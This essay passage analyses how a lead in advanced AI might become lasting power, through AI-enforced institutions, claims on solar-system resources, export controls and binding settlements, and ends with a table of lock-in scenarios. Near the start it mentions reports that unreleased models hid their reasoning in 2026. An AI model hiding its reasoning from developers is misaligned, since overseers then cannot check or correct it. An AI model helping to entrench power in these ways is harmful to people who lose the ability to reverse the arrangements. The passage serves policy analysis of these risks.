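An error in the original design could be worse than any of these, because the institution would preserve it too. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. A system with no means of repeal would still be enforcing the ban. An amendment procedure would let people correct mistakes, but later rulers could also use it to abandon the original aims. The error might also lie in the AI's training. Some unreleased models reportedly hid their reasoning in 2026, so developers cannot yet guarantee the second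 premise.

These objections are much stronger against the claim that a regime could last millions of years than against the claim that it could last a century. A regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly risk of collapse is below 0.00007 per cent. For a century, which is still longer than most people live, 0.7 per cent is low enough.

Hanson also thinks nobody could impose lasting values on the whole world without an extremely fast takeoff, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill considers a fast takeoff fairly likely and expects one country or alliance to gain a decisive advantage from it. Hanson wrote before AI did a significant share of AI research, so the evidence has since moved somewhat towards MacAskill's view.

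### Taking a share of the solar system

Most of the mechanisms above require someone to keep enforcing an arrangement. Owning resources might need less enforcement, and Davidson thinks it could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials were not a limit, a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold.

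In his example, a country's large technological lead lets it grow until it produces 90 per cent of world output. When it eventually reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps its advantage even when everyone has the same technology.

Suppose the country would produce a quarter of world output if technology were equal everywhere. Without the resources in space, its share would fall from 90 per cent to 25 once other countries caught up. With nine tenths of those resources, its share would stay at about 90 per cent, because the energy available on Earth would be negligible by comparison. To keep its share, the country would only have to claim resources in space in proportion to its output while it still led.

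Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of the resources in space. If each country's share of those resources matched its share of output, the division would preserve an existing imbalance but not create one. A first mover might get a larger share than that. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company might use resources in the solar system to dominate all others without military action.

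Such an advantage might come from access to space itself. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They also considered whether the United States could use space-based weapons to keep rivals out, and how rivals might fight back. A lead in rockets might therefore matter more than a lead in output.

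Davidson also sets aside military intervention. Other countries might attack launch sites if they realised they were about to become permanently weaker, or the leader might reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is another obstacle because it forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a member can leave with a year's notice.

Even a successful claim would last only if its owner could defend it against equally advanced rivals. Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land in 1920 and lost almost all of it within fifty years, largely because the people who lived there wanted to govern themselves. The rest of the solar system has no inhabitants to rebel, but rivals could still attack, so how long a claim lasted would depend heavily on whether defence is easier than attack.

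MacAskill thinks a star system might be much easier to defend because of the distances between stars. If so, whoever received one at the start could keep it indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. The spacecraft would carry AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. All of this is conjecture, and nobody has built any of the necessary machines.

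### Amodei's claim and the case for reversal

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei suggested a way to make a lead last that does not depend on space. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If export controls kept China from getting that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

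He said it was unclear whether such a world would last. He also thought a world in which both countries had powerful AI would not necessarily be balanced, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead itself. He said his aim was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

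There are good reasons to expect a lead to reverse. The gap in capability would shrink once the leader reached a limit, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts argue espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The record so far also suggests reversal, since none of OpenAI's leading models from GPT-4 onwards has gone unmatched for a full year.

An American lead might also outlive American democracy, since a monopoly on superintelligence could, as Rendall and colleagues point out, empower dictators at home.

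Amodei describes a way to prolong a lead but does not say what would remain if the lead ended anyway. Rivals could well catch up and still have to live with a captured state, a treaty or a division of resources that dates from when they were behind.

### Settlements that bind the leader

Winners of major wars have faced a similar situation, holding a large but probably temporary advantage. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares this advantage to a windfall. The winner can use it to dominate, abandon the others and go home, or try to turn it into an order that weaker states will accept.

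To win weaker states' acceptance, the leader has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. In what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, the leader joins institutions that limit what it can do with its power, and in return the weaker states commit to an order that favours it. A weaker state then loses less when a dispute goes against it, because the winner cannot use a temporary advantage to take everything. Ikenberry finds early signs of this strategy in the settlement of 1815, more in that of 1919, and the fullest version after 1945, when the United States helped create the United Nations, NATO and new economic institutions.

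Suppose a leader expects to be dominant for three years and then only as strong as everyone else combined. If it dominates, it gets 70 a year and the others get 10, because coercion and resistance waste the remaining 20 of a possible 100. Once the two sides are equal and hostile, each gets 40. Under a settlement, the leader would get 55 a year throughout and the others 45. The others would gain immediately. Compared with dominating while it could, the leader would lose 15 a year for three years and then gain 15 a year, so it would be better off overall from the seventh year.

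The bargain is weakest in the fourth year, when the others are strong enough to demand half and the leader has to trust them not to. Ikenberry's answer is that institutions are "sticky", especially between democracies, because they create commitments and connections that are hard to abandon. He also expects a bigger imbalance of power to make such a bargain more likely, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. That may not be true of an AI leader so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

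The historical evidence is mixed on whether a settlement that binds the power that made it lasts longer than an imposed one. NATO, which countries joined voluntarily, outlived the Soviet-controlled Warsaw Pact. But American occupation officials largely wrote Japan's 1947 constitution, and Japan did not amend it in its first 75 years. An imposed arrangement can last if the people living under it come to want it.

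Ikenberry's best evidence is that the Western order survived the end of the Cold War, when many scholars expected America's allies to drift away or unite against the United States. However, the United States was then further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. The order survived the loss of its common enemy while that lead was intact, so its survival does not show whether it could outlast the lead.

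Critics also doubt that such institutions restrain the strongest state. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's account of restraint but is sceptical of this part of the theory. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, and Ikenberry considered that war when he reassessed his argument in *Reflections on After victory* (2019).

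More recently, the United States has withdrawn from some of these institutions. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes its exits from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements under both Trump administrations, and predicts a fragmented world of regional orders rather than a complete collapse. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* reports that a growing number of Americans think the post-war order is already dead, but disputes that view. The order is under strain partly because the United States, its main author, stopped wanting to bind itself before any rival had clearly overtaken it.

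The 1945 settlement gave Britain and France permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. They still have them, although both have lost their empires and several other countries now have larger economies. Changing this requires the approval of all five permanent members, so neither country can lose its veto without agreeing to it. The rule depends only on other countries preferring the UN as it is to no UN, not on Britain or France being strong.

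An AI-enforced treaty could hold the leading country to its promises even after its voters elected a government that wanted to leave. That would correct the main weakness of the post-war order, but it would also take away voters' power to reverse the commitment.

### Duration, secrecy and restraint together

The table below is informed conjecture, based on the assumption that rivals eventually catch up. "Holds back" means that the holder does not try to dominate but does not bind itself either.

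| Length of lead | Do rivals know? | What the holder does | What would probably persist | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | No | Seeks control | A captured state, if machines already do most of its policing and fighting | Foreign rivals that catch up do not restore the citizens' power |
| Months | Yes | Seeks control | Little except the damage from any conflict | Rivals can resist or wait, and the holder has no time to build much |
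| Months | No | Holds back | Almost nothing | Rivals catch up without knowing that they were in danger |
| Months | Yes | Holds back | Safety research that others adopt | The findings stay useful, but the example binds nobody |
| Months | Yes | Binds itself and others | A simple agreement, such as limits on the largest data centres | Rivals will soon be equals, so they accept only terms they would keep as equals |
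| Years | No | Seeks control | Control of armed forces and key industries, possibly for good | The holder can build before anyone resists, if it can hide the building |
| Years | Yes | Seeks control | An imposed order and a large share of space resources, or the results of a war | Rivals have time to act, and the outcome depends on whether they do so early |
| Years | No | Holds back | Wealth and knowledge, but no new political order | Nobody else has agreed to anything, and new leaders may choose differently |
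| Years | Yes | Holds back | The existing balance of power, until another project takes the lead | The holder's restraint does not bind its successors |
| Years | Yes | Binds itself and others | A detailed treaty or constitution, good or bad | Every party has a reason to keep it, and AI could enforce it between equals |

A holder that builds factories or weapons for years will probably reveal itself, so a long lead is hard to keep secret. A short secret lead is more plausible, and the most durable arrangement its holder could set up is a dictatorship at home. A good international agreement takes longer, because other governments have to learn about the lead, believe it exists and negotiate. A holder with little time could therefore make a bad arrangement permanent more easily than a good one.

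### Entrenchment by consent

A restrained holder might invite other countries to agree on rules for the long term. If they all accepted, the rules could last longer than anything the holder could impose, but they would not necessarily be good.

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 agreed to give every state an equal vote in the Senate, and to forbid any amendment that took this away from a state without its consent. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. The delegates also agreed to protect the import of enslaved people until 1808, and to forbid any amendment that ended this protection sooner. Enslaved people had no part in this agreement. MacAskill suggests that the delegates may yet shape the very distant future, if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the Constitution's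 liberal ideas. Their worst compromise, the protection of the slave trade, could have had the same lasting influence.

An agreement on how to divide space would raise similar problems. Giving star systems to whoever arrived first would favour the holder of the lead, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A procedure based on a principle of fairness could entrench a mistaken one. Future generations would live with the result without having agreed to it. If their rulers had designed them to approve of it, their approval would not show that it was good.

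The parties could protect themselves against mistakes with an expiry date or a procedure for amendments. Either would make the arrangement less durable, and a government that disliked it could wait for it to expire or for a chance to amend it. The protection is probably worth the loss of durability while people still disagree about what a good future would be.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries and hold back change could also impose its own values. He thinks many people would support such a power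 because they believe their present values are right. An expiry date for the central power would answer part of this objection, but only if that power did not control the forces needed to dissolve it.
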